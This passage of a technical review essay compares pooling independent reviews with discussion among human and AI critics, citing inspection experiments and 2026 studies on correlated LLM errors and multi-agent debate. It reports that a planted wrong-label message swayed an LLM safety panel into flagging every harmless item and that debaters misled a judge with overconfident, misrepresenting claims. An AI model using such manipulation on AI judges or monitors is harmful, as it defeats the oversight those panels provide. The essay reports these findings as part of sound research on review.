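This reasoning comes from research on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately so that one version can compensate for another's errors. The method relies on the versions failing independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions often failed on the same inputs, partly because programmers interpreted ambiguous specifications in the same way.

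Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained how this could happen without any contact between the teams. Some inputs are hard for every team's program, such as a landing in turbulent wind for flight-control software. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams whose different methods make different inputs hard for them. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied both models to the search for errors in a single program in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*.

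Let θ(i) be the probability that a critic misses error i. Two critics of the same kind both miss it with probability θ(i)². Averaged over all errors, this is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is what the simple formula gives. The second is the variance in difficulty, which can't be negative, so the simple formula underestimates how many errors both critics miss unless all errors are equally hard. In the example, θ is 0.45 for easy errors and 0.95 for hard ones, with a mean of 0.70 and a variance of 0.0625. Two such critics both miss 0.49 + 0.0625, or about 55%, of the errors.

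For two different critics, A and B, the covariance of their miss rates replaces the variance:

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

If the errors that are easy for A are hard for B, and vice versa, the covariance is −0.0625. The pair then misses about 43% of the errors, fewer than if their misses were independent.

| Two critics with 30% recall each | First half of the errors | Second half | Pool's recall |
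|---|---|---|---|
| Same strengths | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| All errors equally hard | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| Opposite strengths | 57% | 57% | 57% |

Littlewood and colleagues also proved that if two critics like A find as many errors as two like B, one of each will find more than either pair. If two As find more errors than two Bs, the mixed pair still beats two Bs but may do worse than two As. A developer who replaces a second copy of a strong critic with a weaker but different one may therefore find fewer errors.

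An experiment on railway signalling software illustrated the model. Students learned either to check code by reading it or to test it by running it, and then searched two programs with eight planted errors each. The analysis covered 27 checkers and 36 testers. In the second program, 94% of the testers and 15% of the checkers missed one error, while 28% of the testers and 81% of the checkers missed another.

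From these miss rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two checkers would miss 25.3% of the errors in the second program, two testers 32.9%, and one of each 17.9%. If the two methods' misses were independent, the mixed pair would miss 21.7%. The methods' strengths were less opposed in the first program, where a mixed pair would miss 19.9%. That is slightly more than if their misses were independent, but still less than two checkers (23.5%) or two testers (28.2%). These figures are calculated rather than observed in real pairs, and eight errors per program is a small sample.

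### Giving reviewers different errors to look for

The obvious way to make reviewers differ is to assign them different errors to look for. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) tried this with 48 graduate students in teams of three, in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*. Porter and Votta (1998) repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent and published it under the same main title. Both experiments used the same water-level and cruise-control documents as the Maryland experiment on second readings.

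Some teams received only a general list of error types, and others received a checklist that all three members used. In the remaining teams, each member followed a "scenario", a set of steps for finding one kind of error. One looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions. All reviewers searched alone for up to two hours and then met for up to two more.

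Student teams with scenarios found 51% of the known errors on average, compared with 35% for the other student teams. Professionals found 38% with scenarios and 21% without. The teams with scenarios did better even though the scenarios covered only about half of the errors that the checklist covered. The professional result comes from only 12 inspections. The four with scenarios found between 27% and 55% of the errors, and the other eight found between 12% and 29%.

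Scenarios gave reviewers a detailed method as well as separate responsibilities, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from dividing up the search. The researchers also didn't assign the methods completely at random. Teams that used scenarios in their first inspection had to use them again in the second, because they couldn't be expected to forget what they had learned. Porter and Votta acknowledge that those teams may simply have been better.

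On average, the meetings did not increase the number of errors found. The professional teams gained 5.0% of the known errors in meetings and lost 6.7%, while the student teams gained 3.9% and lost 7.2%. These losses look small because they are percentages of all the known errors in the document. The professional teams reported about 26.5% of the errors on average, so their pooled lists must have contained about 28.2%. They therefore lost about 24% of the errors they had found before meeting (6.7 out of 28.2). The same calculation gives about 16% for the students.

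Perspective-based reading divides the work by point of view instead of by type of error. In the experiment by Kuno and colleagues, Mitsubishi's developers searched for errors from points of view such as the customer's or the tester's. All of the teams used this method, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

Biffl and Halling (2003), in *Investigating the defect detection effectiveness and cost benefit of nominal inspection teams*, studied combinations of reading techniques in teams whose members never communicate. They used experimental data and a probabilistic model to estimate what different teams would find. Teams that combined techniques were considerably more effective than teams that used only the best single technique, however much time the reviewers spent. Above a certain team size, choosing the right mix mattered more than adding another reviewer. You would expect this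 if different techniques make different errors hard to find, since another reviewer using the same technique would mostly find the easy ones again.

### How many reviewers are enough

Recommended sizes for an inspection team range from 2 to 12 people. In Porter and colleagues' study of code inspections at AT&T, teams of two found as many errors as teams of four, and single reviewers found fewer. This seems to contradict the union formula, in which every extra reviewer who can find any errors raises expected recall.

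Boodoo and colleagues suggest that small experiments can easily miss a difference between team sizes. They simulated experiments in which teams of four reviewers found more errors than teams of two. With five teams of each size, only 58% of the simulated experiments detected the difference, compared with 96% with ten teams of each size. The AT&T teams also held meetings, where a larger team may lose more of the errors its members found. The formula doesn't account for this loss because it describes only pooled lists.

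Boodoo and colleagues then looked for the best team size for pooling. Sixteen professionals each searched an 18-page software design alone, and the researchers pooled their lists for every possible team of two to 15 people. The best size depended on how much it cost to find and fix the remaining errors later. When that cost per error was at least 13 times what a reviewer typically spent finding one, the best team had 15 members, the largest size they tried. Adding a meeting made the best team smaller, because every extra member also had to attend. But with only 16 reviewers, the teams of 15 had nearly the same members, and every reviewer had read the same document.

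In an earlier experiment by Schneider and colleagues (1992), which Boodoo and colleagues describe, 27 graduate students formed nine teams of three. Each team searched for errors and met separately, and a moderator then pooled the nine joint reports. The average team found 35% of the errors, and the pooled reports contained 78%. If the teams had found errors independently and every error had been equally hard to find, the pooled reports would have contained 1 − 0.65⁹, or about 98%. Teams can evidently share blind spots even when they meet separately. The experiment also shows that meetings and pooling can be combined.

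### Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

A developer can give AI critics different instructions, as Porter's team did with its reviewers, or use different models. The second approach assumes that models from different companies have different weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

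Models from the same company tended to choose the same wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a measure that also uses the probability a model assigns to each answer. Developers who combine the strongest models available may therefore get less variety than they would expect from the number of companies.

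*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a higher figure for forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. By the formula for the effective number of independent voters, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and three with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. The human range comes from other research, though, and on some questions every forecaster is wrong because the outcome was hard to foresee.

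These studies are better evidence about voting than about pooling, since a pool misses an error only if every critic misses it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. A pool would have contained those right answers, but someone would still have had to recognise them.

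Shared misconceptions can also cause false alarms. If two critics misunderstand a programming rule in the same way, both may object to the same correct code, and their agreement will make the false alarm look more credible. A model that filters the pool can have the same misconception. Kim and colleagues found that a model that judged others by its own answers overrated less accurate models, because it marked their wrong answers correct when it had made the same mistake.

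### Whether AI critics miss the same errors

Programs written by AI agents tend to fail together, much as programs written by humans do. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's test with 48 programs written by AI agents. It counted 429 cases of programs failing together, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the faults came from a few weaknesses in the specification. Switching to a different model can't easily prevent those faults, because it would read the same specification.

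A critic can also be misled by the work it is reviewing. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a faulty condition in the Selenium project that every model tested approved. A comment in the code and the description of the change both said that the code worked as intended, and the models' reviews relied on those claims. Adding another company's model did not remove this blind spot, but giving one critic the code without the description might.

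Even so, different models can find different errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, two readings by the same model found 64 of 150 known errors, or 42.7%. Replacing one of them with a reading by a GPT model, using the same prompt, raised this to 85 errors, or 56.7%. The gain was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 22. Both critics in the mixed pair found 35 of the 85 errors, and only one critic found each of the other 50.

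However, the two models in the mixed pair did not have opposite strengths. Their two readings made 85 + 35 = 120 true findings, so their recalls add up to 80%. Independent critics with those recalls would have found at least 64% of the errors between them. The pair found only 56.7%, which suggests that the two models tended to miss some of the same errors, though less so than two readings by one model. Part of the gain may also have come from the second model being a better critic.

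*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It pooled the findings of Claude Haiku 4.5 with those of one other model on 150 code changes, and the combined score for recall and precision fell. The paper attributes this to the models finding largely the same errors, so that the second one mostly added false alarms. As evidence, it reports that all five models in the study found something in 55 of the changes and that none did in 19. But in the other 76, about half the total, some models found something and others found nothing. This suggests considerable variety, even if it did not make up for the extra false alarms. Dong's pool of three groups of critics also raised many false alarms, with 48.2% recall and a false-alarm rate of 36.0%.

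*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) compared where reviewers of scientific papers made their comments. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and several more efficient models, whose comments were pooled, all worked in the same review software. Only about 32% of the paragraphs flagged by at least one of these three sources were flagged by all three. Human reviewers and AI systems also flagged largely different paragraphs. These results show that the reviewers' attention differed, but not that they found different errors, since some comments may have been false alarms.

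### A different critic or a better one

Using a different model as the reviewer can do harm if it is a weaker critic. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each write programs for 116 problems. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other's, without running them, and returned either the original or a corrected version. Hidden tests determined which programs worked.

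| Author | Reviewing model | Faulty programs repaired | Working programs broken | Share that worked, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% → 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% → 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% → 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% → 82.8% |

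Claude repaired more of GPT-5.5's faulty programs than GPT-5.5 did, but Claude was also the better programmer. GPT-5.5 repaired no more of Claude's faulty programs than Claude did, and it broke 13 of Claude's working ones. Difference alone therefore did not make a model a better reviewer, which fits the view of Sauer and colleagues that individual expertise has the greatest influence on a review.

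In the experiment, critics rewrote programs instead of listing errors, so a critic that wrongly objected to a working program could ruin it. In a pool, the same mistake would only add a false alarm that someone could reject. A weak critic would therefore probably do less damage in a pool, though someone would still have to spend time checking its findings. Also, at least one of Claude's 26 repairs only removed stray formatting that had prevented the tests from running.

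### Pooling people with AI agents

People should differ from an AI critic more than another language model does. Yang and colleagues measured how much the errors caught by people and by AI agents overlap, using CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,000 code changes from open-source projects, each with a known error. People caught 50% of the errors, and the best agent, based on Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% in its five most important comments. Together they caught 82.1%.

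The human score of 50% follows from how the researchers built the benchmark. Half of the errors came from comments that human reviewers had made before a change became part of the program, and the other half were errors that people found and fixed only later. The original reviewers had therefore caught all of the first half and none of the second.

The agent caught 79.6% of the errors that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, and the average of these is 71.9%. The pool contains all of the first half and 64.2% of the second:

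(100 + 64.2)/2 = 82.1%.

A different mixture of errors would have given different totals. If 80% of the errors had been ones that reviewers caught, people would have scored 80%, the same agent about 76.5% and the pool about 93%, so people would have appeared better than the agent. Yang and colleagues say they found similar numbers of both kinds while building the benchmark, but they sampled and filtered each kind separately. Neither half includes errors that nobody noticed.

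The agent caught nearly two-thirds of the errors that human reviewers had missed and about four-fifths of those they had caught, so each found errors that the other missed. Some errors were also hard for both. If the agent had been equally likely to catch an error whether or not people had caught it, the pool would have found about 86% of all the errors. People were relatively better at finding errors that make code hard to maintain, and agents at finding severe errors.

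Yang and colleagues also tested an approach similar to Porter's scenarios, in which one agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol divided the search among several helpers. Compared with a single agent, recall rose from 49.0% to 55.0% on errors that human reviewers had missed, but fell from 65.6% to 61.9% on those they had caught. Merging three complete reviews by the same model gave recall of 53.6% and 68.0%, respectively, at a similar cost. Dividing the search may therefore find more of the less obvious errors and fewer of the more obvious ones, although its advantage over merging on the former is only 1.4 points.

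### More to exchange and more to lose

Critics that differ from one another improve a pool without any discussion, because every error that only one of them finds goes into the report. In a meeting, they can also share more findings that the others missed. A critic that rarely checks for security problems might find a security hole after it is shown a similar one. But their findings more often come from only one critic, and groups are most likely to drop those.

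The two pairs of critics from the beginning of this section show how much this matters. Suppose the work contains 100 errors, and the meeting keeps every error that both critics found but loses some of the errors that only one critic found. The last two columns exclude meeting gains.

| Two critics with 30% recall each | Found by both | Lone findings | Pool | Meeting loses 30% of lone findings | Meeting loses 50% |
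|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same strengths | 15.3 | 29.5 | 44.8 | 35.9 | 30.0 |
| Opposite strengths | 2.8 | 54.5 | 57.3 | 40.9 | 30.0 |

Choosing critics with opposite strengths adds 12.5 errors to the pool, but only five to the meeting's report if the meeting loses 30% of the errors that only one critic found. If it loses half of them, the advantage disappears, and if it loses more, the more varied pair does worse. The threshold is half for any two critics with 30% recall, because they always make 60 true findings in total. Each shared error accounts for two of these findings and each of the others for one, so a meeting that keeps all the shared errors and half the others always reports 30 errors.

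The more varied pair also has fewer errors left to discover. If its meeting lost 30% of the errors that only one critic had found, the pair would have to find about 16 of the 43 errors that both had missed, or 38%, to match its pooled critiques. The similar pair would need to find only about nine of 55, or 16%. To make up for this difference, hearing about unfamiliar kinds of error would have to make the varied pair much better at finding new ones.

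The human experiments show no sign of such an effect. Porter and Votta found no correlation between a team's search method and its meeting gains, losses or net change. They could have missed a moderate effect, since they had 32 student inspections and 12 professional ones, but scenarios clearly helped individual search far more than they helped the meeting.

Merging findings without a discussion can also lose the benefit of using different critics. Yang and colleagues had an agent merge three reviews into one, either from three runs of GPT-5.6 Sol or from one run each of Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The three models were about equally good on their own. Averaged over both halves of the benchmark, the top five comments in the merged reviews caught 60.8% of the errors when the reviews came from Sol alone and 59.8% when they came from the three models. By Littlewood's reasoning, critics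 of similar quality but different strengths should have produced a better pool. But the merged reviews from the three models were shorter, averaging about 3.4 findings compared with 3.9. The merging agent may have discarded findings because only one model had reported them.

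## What experiments with interacting AI critics show

Hardly any experiments compare a discussion between AI critics with the pool of the same critics' independent findings. The closest comparison seems to be in a study of faulty mathematical steps by Wang and colleagues, who pooled each panel's initial critiques and compared them with the same panel's report after discussion. For the panel of five leading models, the pool contained 88.4% of the faulty steps, and the report contained 87.1%. The discussion also took more computation, because it added further rounds to the same critiques.

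With only 200 solutions, a gap of 1.3 points amounts to very few steps. The panel also had few errors left to find, because one member, GPT-5.4, already did nearly as well on this task as any critic could. Only one panel, made up of three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, benefited from discussion mainly by recovering missed errors. Wang and colleagues expect this to happen more often on harder tasks, where critics miss more errors on their own.

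### A critic that checks another critic

Qiu and Gill also tested pooled critiques, though not from the same critics that held the discussion. In their method, Adversarial Review, a programming agent writes code and a first critic lists its bugs. A second critic reads the code and the list, then says whether each reported bug is real and whether any are missing. The first critic replies with a revised list, and the two continue until they agree or have gone through five rounds. The programming agent edits the code only after this exchange, and the critics then start again on the new version. The process ends when the critics immediately agree that nothing is wrong.

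The first experiment used 105 programming tasks, 57 of them hard, and used hidden tests to check whether each program worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played every role. In the pooled version, the programming agent received the findings of two independent critics. In the merged version, three critics worked independently and a fourth model combined their reviews.

| Method | Programs that worked | Hard tasks solved, out of 57 |
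|---|---|---|
| No review | 77% | 35 |
| One critic | 77% | 36 |
| Two critics, pooled | 75% | 34 |
| Three critics, merged | 82% | 39 |
| Two critics that discuss | 87% | 43 |

(The paper's text gives 85% for the merged version, which would reduce the lead of the discussing critics to two points.)

Discussion's 12-point lead over pooling may not come from the discussion itself, because the two methods also differed in how many times the programming agent could edit its code. The agent edited only once after reading the pooled critiques, while the discussing critics could trigger repeated edits and review each new version. Those extra rounds could fix more bugs even if the critics never communicated. A fair control would have let the two independent critics review every new version too.

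The pooled critiques also didn't help, since slightly fewer programs worked after that review than without one. Perhaps the critics found few bugs, or the agent failed to fix what they found in a single edit. We can't tell which from the share of working programs. Qiu and Gill didn't equalise the amount of computing, and they only estimated token use on this test from the number of model calls.

Their second test avoids the problem of repeated edits, because the critics only had to comment on 100 real code changes. Another model, GPT-5.2, compared their comments with those of the human reviewers. The researchers scored each method by F1, which combines recall with precision. If a report contains T true errors and F false alarms and misses M errors, then

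F1 = 2T/(2T + F + M).

The discussing critics scored lowest, at 0.457. A single critic scored 0.495, three merged critics 0.501 and two pooled critics 0.503.

### Two ways the discussion failed

Qiu and Gill read the transcripts to find out why. In one case, the first critic reported a real bug along with two or three doubtful concerns. The second critic was supposed to remove mistaken reports, but it agreed with all of them and added another speculative bug. The judging model classed three of the final review's five comments as fabricated, and the F1 for that change was 0.250.

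The other case is the lost bug mentioned at the beginning. The first critic had approved the change, and the second objected that it contained a bug, which the researchers later confirmed by hand. The first critic answered with a general argument about the file and cited no code. The second critic then withdrew its objection, and the bug disappeared from the review. The three merged critics reported it. Because the second critic raised the bug only after reading the first one's review, a count of errors that critics found alone and then lost would not include this case.

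Qiu and Gill responded by changing the instructions so that the second critic had to agree, cite code that contradicted a reported bug, or raise a concern without such evidence. If it agreed, the first critic had to keep all its findings. If it cited code, the first critic had to revise or drop the finding. If it only raised a concern, the first critic had to look for code that settled the matter, and couldn't drop a finding merely because the second had called it speculative. The first critic also had to include any bug the second said it had missed.

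With these rules, F1 rose to 0.533, the highest score in the test. But the rules also make the discussion more like pooling, since findings from both critics go into the review unless there is evidence against them. Two independent critics followed by a filter with the same evidence requirement might have done just as well.

The researchers also wrote the new rules after studying failures on this benchmark, then tested them on the same 100 changes. They did not make similar improvements to the pooled critics' instructions. The revised discussion therefore had an advantage over pooling that might not carry over to new code.

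A lead of 0.03 is also small compared with the variation between runs. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, pooling two readings by the same model gave a recall of 30.0% to 42.7%, depending on which runs were pooled. Qiu and Gill give one score for each method, with no margin of error.

F1 can't show whether the new rules helped the critics find more errors, either. In the file-server example, the pool and the meeting each reported six of the ten errors, but the meeting scored higher because it raised fewer false alarms. The pool raised five, for an F1 of 12/21, or 0.57, and the meeting raised two, for an F1 of 12/18, or 0.67.

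In a third test, the original version of the method solved 75.2% of 500 real software issues, compared with 72.6% for the merged critics and 71.6% without review. It used about 4.5 times as many tokens as working without review. The test did not include pooled critics. One issue involved a function that erased display settings. The first critic overlooked the cause, but the second noticed it immediately, and only the resulting repair passed the hidden tests. In another issue, the first critic asked about a use of the program that the issue didn't mention. The second critic did not object, so the programming agent made an unnecessary change and the program failed.

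### Debates over whether an answer contains an error

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of models check 420 answers by GPT-4, about 62% of which contained an error. The answers came from three tasks: writing mathematics problems, verifying facts and judging whether a question was answerable. Each critic gave a verdict on the whole answer instead of listing its errors. The researchers used the F2 score, which gives more weight to recall:

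F2 = 5T/(5T + F + 4M).

A missed error therefore counts four times as much as a false alarm.

The researchers compared three kinds of debate. In a competitive debate, the two models argue for opposite verdicts and a judge chooses between them. In a consensus-seeking debate, the models revise their verdicts to reach agreement. In a collaborative debate, which the researchers proposed, each model looks for evidence that the other missed, accepts its valid points and names a possible weakness in its own argument. A program checks that quotations match the original text, and a judge gives the final verdict. GPT-4o-mini was the judge and also one of the debaters in every pair below. The table gives F2 as a percentage, averaged over the three tasks.

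| GPT-4o-mini's partner | GPT-4o-mini alone | Partner alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 81.7 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 74.1 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Mistral Small | 82.2 | 55.0 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |

Competitive debate did badly because it sharply reduced recall. On the task about answerable questions, the published scores imply that GPT-4o-mini caught 68 of the 87 errors alone and DeepSeek-R1 caught 47. After the two models debated competitively, the judge caught only 10. Chen and colleagues found that debaters on the wrong side misrepresented the requirements and made overconfident claims, which misled the judge.

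In the consensus-seeking debates, the stronger model often abandoned a correct verdict and agreed with the weaker model. Chen and colleagues describe the result as close to the average of the two models. With DeepSeek-R1, for example, the debate scored 79.2, while the two models alone averaged 78.2. But when the models were about equally good, as with GPT-4o-mini and Llama, consensus-seeking debate scored higher than either model alone.

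The collaborative debate did best with GPT-4o-mini and Llama, scoring 83.5 over ten repeated runs, compared with 82.1 for consensus-seeking and 81.0 for GPT-4o-mini alone. It also beat a majority vote over repeated answers from a single model when both used about 14,700 tokens, so the extra computing doesn't explain the whole advantage. A vote over repeated answers from both models levelled off at about 82, even with 28 calls. But when Mistral Small replaced Llama, the collaborative debate averaged 79.4 over ten runs, below the 81.0 that GPT-4o-mini, the better model, scored alone. When both debaters were GPT-4o-mini, every kind of debate did worse than a single critic.

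### What pooling would have achieved in these debates

Chen and colleagues compared debate with votes and single critics, but not with pooling, which would flag every answer that either model flags. In their method, two models first give independent verdicts and hold a collaborative debate only if they disagree. If both approve an answer, the method approves it too, so pooling their initial verdicts must give at least as high a recall.

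On the task about answerable questions, the scores for GPT-4o-mini and Llama imply that the collaborative debate caught 78 of the 87 errors and wrongly flagged 42 of the 53 correct answers. This gives an F2 of 390/468, or 83.3%. Pooling the initial verdicts would have produced all of those flags and possibly more.

In the worst case for pooling, the additional flags would include all 11 remaining correct answers and none of the remaining errors, giving an F2 of 390/479, or 81.4%. In the best case, the pool would catch all nine remaining errors without any more false alarms and score 91.2%. Either way, pooling would have beaten the consensus-seeking debate, which scored 80.3%, and each model alone. At worst, it would have scored about two points less than the collaborative debate.

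The F2 score is also a weak test of judgement on this benchmark, because so many of the answers contain errors that a higher score may only mean a method flags more answers. A critic that flagged every answer would average about 89%, higher than any of the debates in the table. On the mathematics task, the collaborative debate between GPT-4o-mini and Llama flagged 135 of the 140 answers, including 48 of the 53 correct ones.

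### Teams of critics compared with one critic

*When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) compared teams of critics with a single critic, and the teams used far more computing. GPT-4o-mini reviewed 328 changes to Java programs. One team, an existing system called Hydra Reviewer, has 18 agents that each check a different aspect of the code, such as security or naming. The agents don't discuss their findings, and another model filters and summarises them. Hydra Reviewer used an average of 47,222 tokens per change, about 29 times the 1,610 used by a single critic whose prompt combined all 18 sets of instructions.

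An AI judge rated 48.6% of the team's reviews fully accurate, compared with 55.8% of the single critic's. This is evidence against an expensive way of dividing up the work, but we can't tell from it whether discussion helps.

The researchers also built a team whose agents did interact. Each agent had a tool for one kind of problem, such as predicting bugs or checking style, and could hand the review to another agent. The control was one agent with all the tools. The team used 35,031 tokens per change, while the single agent used 3,667.

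The judge rated 74.9% of the interacting team's reviews fully accurate, compared with 63.6% of the single agent's. When partly accurate reviews were included, the single agent's share was higher (89.3% versus 85.9%). About 20% of the team's reviews contained no request for a useful change to the code, compared with about 2% of the single agent's.

Li and colleagues couldn't measure recall because they had no complete list of the errors in the code changes. As an indirect test, they gave the reviews to a model that repaired the code. Repairs based on Hydra Reviewer's comments left more problems in 15 of 18 categories than repairs based on the single critic's. The interacting team and its single-agent control led to repairs of similar quality. AI judges counted the remaining problems, and in some categories their counts agreed only moderately with human programmers' counts.

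*The More the Better?* (Liu, 2026) used a better control for a team, although the team's members did not communicate. Three agents each checked two of the six requirements for a credit memo, a document that assesses a loan applicant. Liu compared the team with one agent that checked all six requirements, and with the combined flags from three readings by that agent. The three readings used as many calls as the team. The 300 computer-generated memos had known errors, so Liu could measure missed errors and false alarms separately.

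On three of the four models, the team caught more of the errors that came with a plausible explanation than a single reading did, by 8 to 10 percentage points. It also raised more false alarms than a single reading on all four models. On the two Claude models, pooling three readings by one agent gave a better balance between missed errors and false alarms than the team did.

Some of the team's false alarms came from agents that did not know what the others were checking. For example, one Claude Sonnet 5.5 agent objected to a sentence that added a housing allowance to an applicant's income, which fell under a requirement the agent had not seen. When Liu showed each agent the other requirements, both Claude models raised fewer false alarms, though the difference was statistically clear for only one. Developers can therefore get some of the benefits of coordination by improving the prompts,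 without having the agents talk to each other.

### Criticism from different models

In *Social Reasoning in Machines*, Pecher (2026) told critics to look for flaws instead of asking them to agree. Four different models answered 100 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Each model then criticised every other model's answers without seeing the other critiques from that round. The models revised their answers in response and repeated the process for four rounds.

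The group's accuracy improved over these rounds, but not when each model revised its answers alone or when the critics sent irrelevant remarks. Groups of four identical models did not improve either, whether the models were small, medium or large. The gains therefore seem to depend on genuine criticism from a different model, not just on another chance to answer. But variety wasn't enough by itself, since a group of four different small models got worse.

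In a hand check of ten questions, valid criticisms were followed by a correct answer about 90% of the time, compared with 53% for invalid ones. Good criticism may have helped the models answer correctly, or the critics and the answering models may both have done better on easy questions.

These results support discussion as a way for models to correct their own answers. They are weaker evidence about finding errors in someone else's work, where critics may not need to change their initial judgments. The debate also used more computation. With four models and four rounds, it needs 68 calls per question, whereas four models that answer once and revise alone four times need 20. Pecher did not compare the debate with a majority vote over the models' initial answers, or with a pool.

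### What changes when critics read other findings first

*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of sharing findings more cleanly than most studies of debate. After a group of AI agents failed at a task, each agent had to identify which part of the system had caused the failure. In the independent condition, each agent wrote a report on what had happened and then voted privately. In the second condition, each agent also read the others' reports before voting. In the third, the agents could also question one another. The researchers combined the votes in the same way in all three conditions.

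One of their systems simulated a trading firm with 12 agents. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the group identified the cause in 85.3% of cases when the agents voted independently, 36.3% after they read one another's reports and 66.7% after they had also asked questions. Reading the reports increased token use by about 28%. The full discussion was less accurate than independent voting even though it used 5.7 times as many tokens.

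The trading records contained a harmless anomaly, a data feed that showed financial results from the future. Many agents mentioned it in their reports, and other agents who read those reports often added the analyst responsible for the data to their list of suspects. They usually kept the real culprit on the list too, but the innocent analyst now had at least as many votes as the culprit.

This is a serious problem for a vote, which here could select only one suspect. A pool of the accusations would still have contained the real culprit, along with more false alarms. Sharing reports also made no significant difference in the study's other two settings, a simulated rehabilitation clinic and a collection of shorter tasks. But in the clinic, letting the agents question one another reduced accuracy by 13 to 16 points with all three models.

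A misleading message can have an even stronger effect. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), six models judged whether items were unsafe, and the panel followed the majority. Without a message from another reviewer, the panel wrongly flagged 43% of the harmless items. When the researchers added a message with the wrong label, the panel flagged all of them. Because the researchers planted the error, the experiment doesn't measure how often critics would send such a message.

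Critics may also become less strict after following a piece of work through several drafts. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that tries to solve open mathematical problems. On one problem, a critic that had seen the history of the work accepted unfinished proofs at seven stages, while a critic without that history rejected them all. Human referees also judged the proof incomplete. This was a single problem, and the system's critics were sometimes too strict. On another problem, a critic rejected every version of a proof that the referees considered correct apart from minor revisions.

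Other evidence favours discussion. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), AI reviewers rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, first alone and then in groups of three. The groups' agreed ratings matched the human reviewers' verdicts better than the pooled individual ratings did. Each model's private rating also became more accurate after the discussion. But these groups had to agree on one rating, whereas a group looking for errors can report every error that any member found.

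## When discussion should beat pooling

After several critics have each read a piece of work alone, the developers may have the resources for either a meeting or more independent readings, but not both. The better choice depends on how each would change the pooled critiques.

Let V be the value of having one more true error in the report, and c the cost of checking one more false alarm. The meeting gains G errors that no critic had found alone, loses L errors that at least one had found, and removes F false alarms. For the same budget, further readings find U more errors and raise A more false alarms. The meeting wins when

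V(G − L) + cF > VU − cA.

F is a net figure, so it is negative if the critics add more false alarms than they remove, as happened in one of the reviews that Qiu and Gill examined. V treats all errors alike, so developers who care most about severe errors should weight G, L and U by severity. Dividing by V and rearranging gives

G + (c/V)(F + A) > L + U.

Costly false alarms therefore favour the meeting twice, through those it removes and through those that further readings would have added.

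### One meeting in two code bases

This example takes U and A from Dong's figures for GPT-5.6 Terra. Four readings flagged about 21% of the faulty programs and 11% of the correct ones, and four more raised those shares by about 9 and 5 percentage points. Suppose a code base has 100 faulty programs, each counting as one error, so that the first four readings find 21 errors. Suppose also that a meeting costs as much as four readings, finds four new errors, drops two that the readings had found, and removes half of the false alarms. These figures for the meeting are invented. Finding a true error saves a programmer an hour, and checking a false alarm wastes ten minutes.

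| | 200 correct programs | 5,000 correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms after four readings | 22 | 550 |
| Meeting: G, L, F | 4, 2, 11 | 4, 2, 275 |
| Four more readings: U, A | 9, 10 | 9, 250 |
| Value of the meeting, in minutes | 230 | 2,870 |
| Value of four more readings, in minutes | 440 | −1,960 |

With 200 correct programs, the readings are worth 60 × 9 − 10 × 10 = 440 minutes, nearly twice as much as the meeting. With 5,000, the meeting is worth far more. The two are worth the same at 400 correct programs, when one program in five is faulty.

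In the larger code base, readings beyond the fourth do more harm than good, so the developers would do better to stop there. The meeting also has to do better than a filter. A filter that removed the same 275 false alarms and lost the same two errors would be worth 2,630 minutes, so the errors that the critics discover in discussion account for only 240 of the meeting's 2,870 minutes.

### An inequality from data cleaning

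In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026) derived a different inequality from experiments at Meta on data cleaning (finding and repairing mistakes in tables). In their debates, a generator model proposes an answer, a critic model challenges it, and the generator revises it, for up to three rounds.

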